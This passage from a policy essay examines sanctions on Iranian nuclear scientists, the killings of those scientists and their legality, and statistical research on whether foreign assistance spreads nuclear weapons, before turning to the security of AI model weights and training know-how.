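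The European Union wrote the UN names into its own law and added others. The United States keeps separate lists. In each case officials can list someone without a trial, usually based on intelligence that they publish only in summary.

The United States expanded its sanctions lists while the UN lists shrank. Many UN listings ended with the nuclear agreement in 2016 and the rest in 2023, though the EU kept its own measures. In 2019 the United States listed a group of scientists connected with SPND, the defence research organisation founded by Fakhrizadeh, which it regards as the successor to Iran's old weapons programme. By the time the UN measures returned in September 2025, Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani were both dead.

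### What a listing changes

An asset freeze blocks a listed person's bank accounts and property in the countries that apply it, and stops people there from paying them. An Iranian professor with a state salary and savings in Tehran has little abroad to freeze. A travel ban matters more because it rules out conferences and training, but it usually comes after the scientist has finished studying. In June 2025 Israel named eleven senior scientists it had killed. At least three had Russian doctorates, all earned by 2004, before the first UN sanctions list.

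Listing did no visible harm to Abbasi-Davani's career. He received a national award for professors in 2007, the year the UN listed him. From 2011 to 2013 he headed the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the civil programme, and he later sat in parliament. The physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi became president of the nationwide Islamic Azad University system in 2018. The United States listed him the following year, and he kept the post until his death.

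Sanctions probably do more to obstruct purchasing. The US Treasury said Borji had helped SPND try to buy equipment for containing explosions, and a supplier who checks the sanctions list will now find his name. But an unlisted colleague or a front company can place the order. Listed organisations can also turn to countries that do not apply the sanctions. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that scientists connected with SPND made at least two secret visits to Russian military research institutions in 2024.

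These examples suggest that sanctions seldom stop an established scientist. They are weaker evidence about younger scientists, some of whom may have avoided SPND because they wanted to study or work abroad.

### Whether the lists helped to choose targets

Iranian officials have alleged that UN sanctions lists and IAEA interviews helped Israel choose its victims. Some of the scientists attacked were already under sanctions. Abbasi-Davani had been on the UN list for more than three years when a bomb wounded him in November 2010. According to profiles by the Institute for Science and International Security, seven of the eleven scientists whom Israel named in 2025 had been under American sanctions. The United States listed one of them, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, the month before Israel killed him.

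The overlap does not prove the charge, because both governments may have worked from the same intelligence. In January 2018 Israeli agents removed a large archive on the weapons programme from a Tehran warehouse. It included meeting notes that record who attended and what they said, so Israel had many of the names before Washington published them in 2019. The profiles also mention no sanctions on the other four scientists.

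Still, the suspicion alone can make inspectors' work harder, because a scientist who believes that talking to them could get him killed has a strong reason not to talk. In 2011 the Associated Press reported that Iran had confirmed to the IAEA that Asghar Hashemitabar worked in its nuclear programme but would not let the agency question him. The United States sanctioned him in 2019, and he was among the eleven.

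### Killings from 1944 to 2020

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases of "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025, and summarise their findings in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. A case counts if a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries have targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have been people working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

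The definition covers murder as well as the work of the Allied and Soviet teams that raced to capture German scientists at the end of the Second World War, partly to employ them. The total of nearly 100 is therefore not a count of deaths, and it leaves out any undiscovered operations.

During the Second World War, the United States planned to kidnap or kill a German atomic scientist, according to William Tobey's article *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*. In the early 1960s, German rocket engineers working in Egypt received threats and letter bombs, which most accounts attribute to Israel. In Paris in 1980, an unknown attacker killed Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian who worked for Iraq's nuclear programme. The same year, someone bombed the home of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, and his company, SNIA Techint. Jordan and Whitlark describe the bombings as an alleged warning by Mossad,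 Israel's foreign intelligence service, to Europeans who were helping Iraq.

The attacks on Iranians are better documented, but for the years before 2025 responsibility still rests mostly on attribution:

| Date | Event | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Ardeshir Hosseinpour dies in Shiraz | Disputed; Iranian authorities blamed a faulty heater |
| January 2010 | A bomb kills Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Alleged: Israel |
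| November 2010 | Bombs kill Majid Shahriari and wound Abbasi-Davani | Alleged: Israel |
| July 2011 | Gunmen kill Darioush Rezaeinejad | Alleged: Israel |
| January 2012 | A bomb kills Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Alleged: Israel |
| November 2020 | Attackers kill Fakhrizadeh | Alleged: Israel |
| June 2025 | Strikes kill at least 14 scientists | Claimed by Israel for eleven named people |
| February 2026 | A strike reportedly kills SPND's current and former heads | Claimed by Israel; Iran did not immediately confirm the deaths |
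| March 2026 | Strikes kill Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, and others | Attributed by journalists to the US-Israeli campaign |

Israel neither confirmed nor denied the killings of 2010 to 2012. American officials reportedly confirmed privately that Israel was involved, but denied that the United States took part. Iran relied heavily on confessions as evidence. It executed Majid Jamali Fashi in May 2012 for killing Ali-Mohammadi, and Western intelligence officials reportedly thought his televised confession was genuine. But another man whom Iran accused, Maziyar Ebrahimi, said after his release that interrogators had tortured him into confessing. The confessions are therefore weak evidence against individuals, even if Israel was probably responsible for the killings in general.

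Hosseinpour's death is the most doubtful case. A private American intelligence company said Mossad had killed him, and his sister later accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Such cases may explain why the Institute for Science and International Security counts six scientists killed before June 2025, while Jordan and Whitlark count ten since 2007.

The first campaign reportedly stopped in 2013, when the Obama administration, which was negotiating with Iran, pressed Israel to end it. Mossad officials had also reportedly concluded that it was too dangerous for their agents.

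### June 2025 and the war of 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day war with Iran by bombing nuclear and military sites. The opening strikes also killed nine nuclear scientists, as Israel announced the next day. The Israel Defense Forces named them and called them "significant knowledge centers" with decades of experience in developing nuclear weapons (IDF 2025). Israel later added two names. Jordan and Whitlark point out that the attack broke with past practice, because earlier operations had usually struck one person at a time, in secret and without a simultaneous bombing campaign.

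Reports during the war put the number of dead scientists at 14 or more. The Institute for Science and International Security later identified 19 people, but not all were targets or even nuclear scientists. One was the wife of a man on the Israeli list. Another, an artificial intelligence researcher, died after an explosion in a building across from his home. Iranian sources disagree on whether a third was an engineer or a specialist in international relations.

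The eleven whom Israel named are easier to assess. All had worked at or with SPND, and nine had taken part in the Amad Plan, Iran's organised weapons programme, which officially ended in 2003. Six knew about explosives or how to detonate them, and at least three knew about computer simulation. Their average age was 60. The Institute favours the view that the loss was severe, and some of its detail comes from unnamed government sources. Its evidence for the men's part in Amad is stronger because much of it comes from the programme's own archive. However, Israel chose which papers to release, and Iran says the archive is fabricated.

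The killings resumed on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States went to war with Iran. In a statement that day, the IDF claimed that the opening strike had killed SPND's chairman, Hossein Jabal Amelian, and his predecessor, Reza Mozaffari-Nia (IDF, 2026). Iran did not immediately confirm this (Shafaq News, *Israeli Army*). The war lasted until June, when the United States and Iran announced a deal to halt it, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026).

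This time the targets included junior scientists as well as senior ones. In *US and Israel are determined to wipe out Iran's nuclear expertise*, Salem and Shalev describe the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a young nuclear scientist. They could find almost nothing about him except a few research papers and his years as a doctoral candidate. An Israeli security source told them that "every link in the nuclear production chain is a target", including libraries, laboratories and the people who could replace those already dead.

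### Why killing scientists might work

The theory is that a programme loses tacit knowledge when it loses experienced people, and that the survivors may be too frightened to continue and possible recruits too frightened to join.

Israeli officials have mostly argued that the killings deprive Iran of experience. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said that removing the senior scientists would significantly damage Iran's ability to rebuild (Agahi 2026, *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*). The Institute for Science and International Security adds that a programme that fears leaks tells each person only part of the work, so probably only a few people knew the latest results and how the parts were supposed to fit together. Israel also bombed what was apparently a copy of the weapons archive, so successors may have fewer papers as well as fewer teachers to learn from.

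Iranian officials replied that the country had plenty of other experts, and one claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. But the president of Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, where five of the eleven had taught, acknowledged that the loss had left a gap that would take time to fill. In April 2025, two months before his death, Abbasi-Davani had said that universities and research centres across the country held nuclear knowledge. Press TV's *Iran's nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), a commentary from Iranian state media, repeats the argument that force cannot erase knowledge held by institutions.

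The archive partly supports this reply. When the leaders of Amad were reducing and hiding the programme in 2003, Tehranchi wanted to document everything they had done. Ali-Mohammadi, who was killed by a bomb seven years later, said they should record the work and keep their best staff in research. Ten of the eleven dead also held university posts, and several had supervised many graduate students. The Institute believes they built up university research partly to train potential recruits for the secret programme.

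A student who learns neutron physics from a weapons designer does not necessarily learn weapons design. By 2025 Amad had been over for more than twenty years, and most of the people who had done its practical work were near retirement. Outsiders do not know whether the killings stopped that generation from passing on its skills, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's theory of lost skill would predict, or came too late because the older men had already passed on what mattered.

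Al Majalla finds that Israel's campaign falls well short of MacKenzie and Spinardi's conditions for uninventing a weapon, because Iran still has specialists, students and possibly Russian help. It concludes that Israel delayed the programme, probably by years, but did not eliminate it.

Whether killings scare other scientists away from weapons work is harder to test, because people who quietly refuse a job leave no record. During the 2025 war, Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on weapons. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said that the earlier killings were the most effective measure against the Iranian programme because they delayed it by years and frightened many scientists into leaving. But he had left the agency before the 2010–2012 campaign began, and he gave no public evidence of how many scientists left.

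A threat deters best if the people who obey it are safe. If Israel also kills those who could become replacements, as a security source told Salem and Shalev, a physicist gains less by staying out of weapons work. According to Al Majalla, Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to guarded housing and replaced those who taught, which suggests that it took the threat seriously. These measures also took experienced people away from their students, which may have deprived Iran of some of the training it needed most.

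### What happened after the earlier killings

Iran's enrichment programme kept growing during the campaign of 2010 to 2012. Abbasi-Davani recovered from the bomb and was running the atomic energy organisation within months. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the 2025 killings did great damage, but it considers the earlier losses disruptive at first and manageable in the long run.

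The clearest example of a political reaction followed Fakhrizadeh's killing in November 2020. Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, install more advanced centrifuges and restrict IAEA monitoring unless other countries eased sanctions. Agahi concludes that the killing led to decisions that expanded the programme. The timing gives some support to this conclusion, but the condition about sanctions points to another motive. The United States had abandoned the nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and many members of parliament wanted to retaliate for that too.

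The law also concerned enrichment, while Fakhrizadeh had directed weapons research. His killing could therefore have slowed one part of Iran's work and accelerated another. According to a press report cited in Tobey (2020, *Overview*), his death was expected to have little effect on the programme as it then stood. Despite the deaths of its scientists, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by June 2025, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapon-grade.

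Jordan and Whitlark reach a similar conclusion from their larger set of cases. They think losing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it, and may make the government want a bomb more. In their summary, they do not estimate how long the delay would last. With only nine programmes, most of which also faced sanctions, sabotage or air strikes, it would be hard to separate the effect of killing scientists from everything else.

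### Estimates since 2025

Specialists differ widely on how close Iran is to a weapon. Nicole Grajewski, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev in spring 2026 that Iran could make one within one to two years if the war stopped and its leaders decided to. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, said in July that Iran could reach "nuclear weapons capability" within weeks if it kept its enriched uranium and continued running advanced centrifuges, according to Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026). The two estimates may not conflict, because enriching the uranium further might take weeks while turning it into a weapon would take much longer. Neither estimate separates the effect of the killings from other factors.

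Grajewski was referring to a simplified gun-type bomb. Many of the scientists killed specialised in explosives and other skills needed for an implosion bomb, and a gun-type bomb uses those skills far less. If Iran chose the cruder design, it could do without some of the expertise it lost when Israel killed them, though the weapon would be harder to fit on a missile.

Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, is more cautious. He told Fox News that Iran would find new managers and scientists but would struggle to replace the experience of those killed, and that the new staff might be afraid. He and his colleagues had identified at least eleven sites linked to weapons work that had been attacked since 2024. He said the damage to buildings and people was easier to identify than its effect on what Iran could do or wanted to do.

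Few outsiders can inspect Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the 2025 attacks, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the agency still had no access to the bombed sites. It had already lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021. The killings made inspection harder still, because inspectors can no longer question the people who knew most about Amad.

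SPND survived the first round. It still had a chairman and a head of research in 2026, when Israel killed them, so it had either kept some of its leaders or replaced them.

Former Israeli officials disagree about how the attacks affected Iran's intentions. Shine said that the dominant voices in Iran now considered nuclear weapons necessary. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, thought the strikes had not fundamentally changed Iran's motives, because its leaders already saw a bomb as the best protection against attack. On either view, a government that has lost scientists but still has uranium has more reason to use what it has left.

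The war could also spread the knowledge it was meant to suppress. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warns that Iranian scientists might sell their expertise to other governments or armed groups if the state became unstable. Agahi recommends offering them civilian work, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists. Such an offer seems unlikely to succeed while another government is threatening to kill the scientists.

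### Whether scientists are lawful targets

Whether a state may lawfully kill a nuclear scientist depends partly on whether there is an armed conflict. In peacetime, international human rights law allows a state to kill someone only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. An Iranian physicist killed while driving to work in 2010 hardly posed such a threat, whatever he was designing. Israel did not publicly defend the killings of Iranian scientists at that time because it did not admit to them.

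In war, a state may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, but it may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 treats weapons research as general support for a war, not direct participation, so a civilian who designs weapons normally remains protected from direct attack. Some of the experts the Committee consulted doubted that this would hold in extreme cases, such as that of the nuclear weapons scientists of the Second World War.

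Israel's best legal argument is that some of the dead were not civilians. Western government sources described Abdolhamid Minouchehr as a member of the armed forces, and a news report described Seddighi Saber as a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards. SPND belongs to the defence ministry, but working for a ministry does not make a civilian employee a soldier, and most of the eleven were also professors. A government would have to establish each person's status separately, and there is little public evidence for several of them and almost none for Kia.

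Israel could also argue that these men were an exception because a nuclear weapon could destroy much of the country. To make that argument, it would need evidence that Iran was building one. American intelligence agencies had found no evidence that Iran was trying to, and the IAEA saw no sign of an organised weapons programme. Citrinowicz, who had worked on Iran for Israeli intelligence, said that anyone who claimed Iran was about to fire a nuclear bomb at Tel Aviv had "no connection to reality". Avner Vilan, another former Israeli security official, replied that Iran had come too close to a bomb.

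An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Many of the scientists' relatives died in the 2025 strikes. A local official said the strike that killed Seddighi Saber killed nine people, injured 33 and destroyed four homes, according to a report collected by Airwars, which records civilian casualties. On 22 March 2026 an air strike killed Saeed Shamghadri, an associate professor of electrical engineering, and his family, Middle East Eye reported, citing the Iranian state news agency. Lewis Turner, who chairs a British committee on academic freedom, told the site that the attacks on Iran's universities might amount to war crimes.

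The moral debate is older than these wars. In his 2012 article, Tobey described such plots as acts of desperation by governments that see no military or diplomatic way to remove a threat to their existence. That description fits the Second World War better than 2025, when Israel was also using its air force and the United States was negotiating with Iran. Citrinowicz thinks Israel took advantage of a strategic opportunity.

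Defenders say that scientists are responsible for what they choose to build. The historian Michael Burleigh compared the killings of Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012 to the Allied bombing of German rocket sites, where few people worried about the engineers, and said he would shed no tears for the Iranians. The journalist Mehdi Hasan called the killings murder and asked what else governments would do once people let them kill in secret without accountability. Burleigh himself acknowledged that if Israel could do this, he could not think of much of an argument against Iran, or anyone else, doing the same.

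## Measuring whether help, or its denial, changes who gets the bomb

All these controls are based on the assumption that foreign help makes a state more likely to get nuclear weapons. A single case cannot test this, because nobody can observe how Pakistan's programme would have gone without Khan. Since 2009 political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of countries. Their results conflict, partly because they count different kinds of help and partly because so few countries have built a bomb.

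### Twelve states that received sensitive help

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) reports the strongest statistical link between receiving help and getting the bomb. He counted a state as having received "sensitive" assistance if another state had helped it design or build a weapon, given it a significant amount of weapon-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He required two sources for each case and found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000: Algeria, Brazil, China, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Japan, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Taiwan. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help.

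Kroenig then used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a state without the bomb will get it in a given year and how that risk varies with the state's circumstances. He controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade. Sensitive help made the risk about eight times as high (an increase of 711 per cent). Among the 18 states that had a weapons programme, it made the risk more than four times as high (an increase of 338 per cent). When he compared recipients only with states that resembled them in other ways, the recipients' risk was about thirteen times as high.

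His cases suggest how help might have this effect. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let them watch French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel had a weapon. When China helped Pakistan with enrichment in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. In both cases the recipient got help from skilled people as well as drawings and equipment, which fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's view of what a newcomer lacks.

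But the statistical result depends on three countries. It held when Kroenig left out any one of them, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when he left out any two. He thought this unsurprising, since only one success with foreign help then remained. That is fair, but so few cases cannot support a precise figure. For states with weapons programmes, his published margin of error runs from almost no effect to a risk about seventeen times as high.

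The measure is also crude, because it records whether a state ever received help but not how much. Kroenig suggests that Egypt, Iraq and Taiwan have no bomb partly because they found little help abroad, yet he counts all three as recipients in his data.

A bigger problem for a government worried about know-how is that he counted only help from states, and left out training and scientific exchange unless they served one of his sensitive purposes. He therefore classified the Soviet Union as unaided, even though Fuchs had given it a description of the American bomb. He listed France and China as Pakistan's suppliers but left out Khan's theft from Urenco. Counting stolen designs might well strengthen the link between help and the bomb, but the study provides little evidence about leaks from companies or about experts who sell their skills.

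Kroenig also found that domestic industry, which export controls can do little to limit, mattered more than foreign help. A state that made its own steel and had a large electricity supply was about thirty times as likely to acquire the bomb as a similar state that did not.

### How selection can create an effect

States that badly want a bomb look harder for help, so states that receive help may succeed more often than other states even if the help is useless.

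Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 states and that help makes no difference. Ten are determined to have a bomb, and five of them succeed. Ten more have half-hearted programmes, which all fail. The other eighty have no programme.

| Invented states | Received help | Of these, got the bomb | Received no help | Of these, got the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
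| Half-hearted | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| No programme | 10 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 4 | 80 | 1 |

Among all 100 states, 20 per cent of those with help got the bomb, against 1.25 per cent of the rest, so help seems to make success sixteen times as likely. Among states with a programme, the figures are 40 and 10 per cent, and help still seems to make success four times as likely. The effect disappears only among determined states, where half succeed whether or not they get help, but no data set records how determined a government was.

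Some of Kroenig's estimates suggest that this kind of selection affected his data. Without controls, recipients were nearly 28 times as likely as other states to acquire the bomb. Adding controls reduced this to eight times, and looking only at states with programmes reduced it to just over four. Some of the raw difference therefore probably reflects which states seek help. The rest could be a real effect of assistance or the result of unmeasured differences in determination. Matching recipients with similar states raised his estimate, but this does not settle the question, because researchers can match states only on recorded characteristics.

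Suppliers also choose whom to help. In other research, Kroenig found that states tend to give sensitive help to countries with which they share an enemy. A country with a dangerous enemy also has more reason to want a bomb. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a mathematical model in which help speeds up the recipient's programme but also lets the donor learn how competent the recipient's scientists are. The donor may accept the risk to get that information, so the countries that receive help may be the ones that already worried the donor.

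Selection can also hide a real effect. If the states that seek help are those with weak programmes, they may often fail even though the help improved their chances.

### Does civilian cooperation matter?

Most nuclear training has a peaceful purpose, so for licensing and visas it matters more whether ordinary civilian cooperation spreads the bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) concluded that it does. Its statistical analysis of more than 2,000 cooperation agreements that governments signed in the second half of the twentieth century found that states with such agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one. The link held even for training nuclear scientists and supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann argued that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

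Kroenig had reported nearly the opposite in a footnote. He found that countries that had ever received help building a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and in some versions of the test the difference was statistically significant. He suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain might be working, with countries giving up weapons in return for civilian technology.

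Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann the following year in *Correspondence*, and he replied. Differences in measurement could explain much of the disagreement. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and a government can sign one without receiving a reactor. Kroenig's test put a country with one small research reactor in the same group as a country with a large nuclear industry. Fuhrmann also looked at which countries started a weapons programme, while Kroenig was mainly interested in which ones finished. A country that trained scientists abroad, began weapons research and then abandoned it could support Fuhrmann's finding without affecting Kroenig's.

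Selection is at least as serious a problem for Fuhrmann's study. A government considering a bomb has good reason to sign agreements that will train its physicists, as South Africa's experience shows. It can call the training peaceful, and may not yet have decided to use it for weapons.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives member states training, expert advice and equipment. They found that states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium processing, were more likely to have a weapons programme. Such help is closer to know-how than an agreement or a reactor, and because it comes through the IAEA, it is less affected by favouritism between allies. But recipients still choose what to ask for, and a state with a secret weapons programme would naturally ask about uranium.

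Later work has been more sceptical about the danger of civilian programmes. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that nuclear power adds to a country's technical ability, but argues that it also has political effects that make proliferation less likely. A nuclear power programme draws attention to the country, so other governments are more likely to notice a weapons project. The programme also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and parts. *Supply to Deny* similarly argues that studies of assistance have overlooked how suppliers used that assistance to strengthen the non-proliferation system.

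Such arguments do not show that civilian know-how is harmless. Few power programmes may have led to weapons partly because worried suppliers attached conditions to their help. If so, a government that dropped those conditions because of the good record might make it easier for future programmes to lead to weapons.

The statistical approach may also be less reliable than the individual papers suggest. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, retested many of the proposed factors and found that most explained little or predicted poorly. With so few nuclear states, many different models can fit the same history.

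### When help slows a programme

Montgomery argued in a 2013 chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, that assistance can hold a programme back, and he returned to the argument in 2025. He writes that those who ask for help are often the least able to use it. Sensitive technology changed hands at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. He traces what happened in particular programmes, and he chose the Khan network because, if help ever speeds up a programme, it should have done so there.

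Montgomery found that Khan's designs made it harder for Pakistan to build centrifuges. Urenco had already abandoned the machine whose plans Khan took. Its rotor consisted of several tubes joined by flexible bellows, and had to pass through speeds at which it vibrated violently. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine with a single rotor that stayed below those speeds. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, while countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own needed an average of two.

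Khan's customers received the same difficult centrifuge, along with used and broken parts. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical knowledge they needed. Iran recognised that the design was poor but did not test a centrifuge with a new design until 2009. North Korea did better because it chose the later P-2 and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

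The shared design also exposed the buyers, because they all needed the same parts and intelligence agencies knew what to look for. By 2000 the American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and they later tracked the parts from the factory onto the *BBC China*. Knowledge of the machines also helped the saboteurs who attacked Iran's enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer virus.

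Montgomery concludes that the spread of these centrifuges was, on balance, a success for non-proliferation. That conclusion is hard to accept in Iran's case. Iran was slow to improve on the centrifuges it had bought, but by June 2025 it had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would have built up that stock sooner without Khan. The comparison of six years with two is also not quite fair, because Pakistan was building a more complicated machine. And an average for countries that succeeded on their own may not apply to a country with less industry.

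Part of the delay he describes came from export controls and intelligence work, which forced buyers to use poor suppliers and then exposed them. If so, the Khan network is evidence that controls can make foreign help less useful, not that governments can safely allow it.

### Badly managed programmes

The political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes many failed nuclear weapons programs to the way governments treat their own scientists. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build weapons. He studies Yugoslavia under Tito, which received much foreign help and never built a bomb. Contacts abroad can make physicists more skilled, but they also give them other projects and employers to choose from.

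Hymans develops the argument about management in his 2012 book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. Programmes that began before 1970 took about seven years on average to produce a bomb. Later ones mostly failed, and the few that succeeded took about seventeen. Hymans blames rulers who interfered in technical work, demanded quick results and promoted loyal people over able ones. A weapons programme needs specialists to report problems honestly, which they may be afraid to do under such a ruler. Montgomery cites research that similarly finds that personal dictatorships seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often.

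The timing does not prove that management was the cause, because the main suppliers began to coordinate their controls in the 1970s, and later programmes also faced sanctions, sabotage and air strikes. Iraq, for example, had poor management but had also lost a reactor to Israeli bombs. Hymans's explanation and the case for export controls may support each other, because a badly run programme has more trouble working around a missing part.

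### Kemp's history of the centrifuge

Kemp's 2014 study, whose estimate of what a small centrifuge plant needs appears above, examined how many countries could make a centrifuge without help, rather than whether help led to a bomb. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the study covered 21 programmes and drew on conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He drew on this history for his count, reported by Nextgov, of fourteen countries that succeeded with modest means.

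Kemp concludes that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Early centrifuge builders needed the best machine tools of their day. Ordinary workshops have since acquired better ones, while the basic centrifuge has not changed. He adds that the basic centrifuge needs no materials that export controls could effectively withhold, and that a secret plant is extremely hard to detect.

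However, building a centrifuge falls far short of building a bomb, and countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and stopped there. Kemp thinks most countries are satisfied to hold the ability in reserve, and value their economic and political ties more than a weapon. Italy and Sweden are also rich and have good engineers, so their success with centrifuges is weak evidence about what Libya could do.

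The states that governments worried about most did not follow this path. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges and concentrated on buying from abroad. Kemp's defenders could answer, roughly as Montgomery does, that these countries could have built a simpler machine but bought foreign ones because they wanted a short cut or lacked confidence. But a government that lacks confidence in its engineers may have good reason, and even if it is wrong, it will still look for suppliers that other governments can block.

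Kemp accepts part of this objection. He told MIT News that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that internal politics and bureaucracy seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Controls on technology can make such weaknesses worse. On his account, then, controls still work against badly run programmes but do much less against a competent government.

Kemp would have governments weaken the motives for wanting a bomb by reducing the threats states face and the prestige weapons bring. Kroenig drew the opposite lesson from his data, that researchers should worry less about which states want nuclear weapons and more about which can make them. Their evidence comes from different periods, which may explain some of the disagreement. China, Israel and Pakistan first received sensitive help between 1958 and 1974, mostly before the barrier Kemp describes had fallen. Help may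 have mattered a great deal then and matter less now. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a review of Kemp's article, interprets it as a case for shifting the balance of policy rather than abandoning controls, and doubts that one article can settle a dispute that has gone on since 1945.

### Counting bombs that nobody built

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of help would not measure the effect of refusing it. A state that one supplier turns away may find another, develop the technology itself or give up. A state that gives up before asking anyone leaves no record, which also makes the years without a single refusal under Part 810 hard to interpret.

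One way to estimate how far policy has limited the spread of nuclear weapons is to compare the number of nuclear states with old forecasts. Knox and Squassoni (2021) put the upper end of President Kennedy's 1963 warning at 25 new nuclear states within a decade. Earlier that year, the US Defense Department had predicted eight new ones, for a total of twelve. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so policy appears to have prevented far more if judged by Kennedy's warning than by the Defense Department's forecast. The Defense Department's total was only three states too high, and some of that difference could be chance.

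The Defense Department expected restraint because of cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, the reactions of other countries and moral pressure. Most of these reasons concern whether a state wants a bomb, so even a correct forecast would not show that controls on know-how had caused the restraint.

Official forecasts are a poor baseline. Koch's *Weapons grade* describes Montgomery's finding that American intelligence analysts had overestimated nuclear threats for decades. If they expected too many bombs, prevention looks more successful than it was. But a forecast can also turn out wrong because governments believed it and acted, as Kennedy was trying to get them to do.

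Governments could learn more from individual refusals than from the total number of nuclear states. They would need to follow each refused buyer for some years and record whether it gave up, found another supplier or built the item at home, and how long that took. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already tell one another when they refuse dual-use exports, so they have part of this record.

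## Applying the same tasks to AI model weights and know-how

Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. A company trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with suitable hardware and software. If the model is strong, both its weights and the knowledge of how to train the next one are worth stealing. The United States made a rule to license exports of weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

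### Weights and training know-how

Model weights resemble technical data because anyone can store them and copy them for almost nothing, but they are more like a finished machine in how readily they can be used. Someone who steals a centrifuge drawing still has to make the rotors, while someone who steals weights can run them as soon as they are loaded onto suitable computers.

The theft can also be quick. If the weights fill one terabyte (8 trillion bits), a line that carries a billion bits a second can send them in about 2.2 hours. A security officer who checks the logs the next morning would discover the theft only after the transfer had finished.

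The know-how for training AI models resembles technical assistance. It includes knowing how to choose the data, how to notice early that a training run is going wrong, and which published methods fail at large scale. Some of it is in code and documents, and some is probably tacit, like a centrifuge builder's skill.

| | Weights | Training know-how |
|---|---|---|
| How it leaves | Someone copies a file | Staff talk, publish or change employers |
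| What the recipient still needs | Computers to run the model | Data, engineers and far more computing power |
| When it loses its value | When a published model is as good | When rivals find the same method |

Rivals may soon find the same method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the same result takes a sixth as much computing a year later. Suppose a company has a secret method that halves the computing a model needs. A rival without it catches up after *t* years, where 6^*t* = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln 6, or 0.39 years (about 4.6 months). Three such secrets, if their effects multiply, would give a lead of about 14 months. By comparison, Union Carbide's 1964 estimates implied that secrecy would delay a foreign centrifuge plant by two or three years.

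The calculation assumes that the rival improves at the average rate and can find other savings in place of the secret. A method that nobody can work around would be worth more.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Computing power is the only rough equivalent of fissile material in AI. Training a strong model takes a great deal of it, but the same computers have many ordinary uses, and no international agency tracks them. Running a copy of a finished model takes much less computing power than training it.

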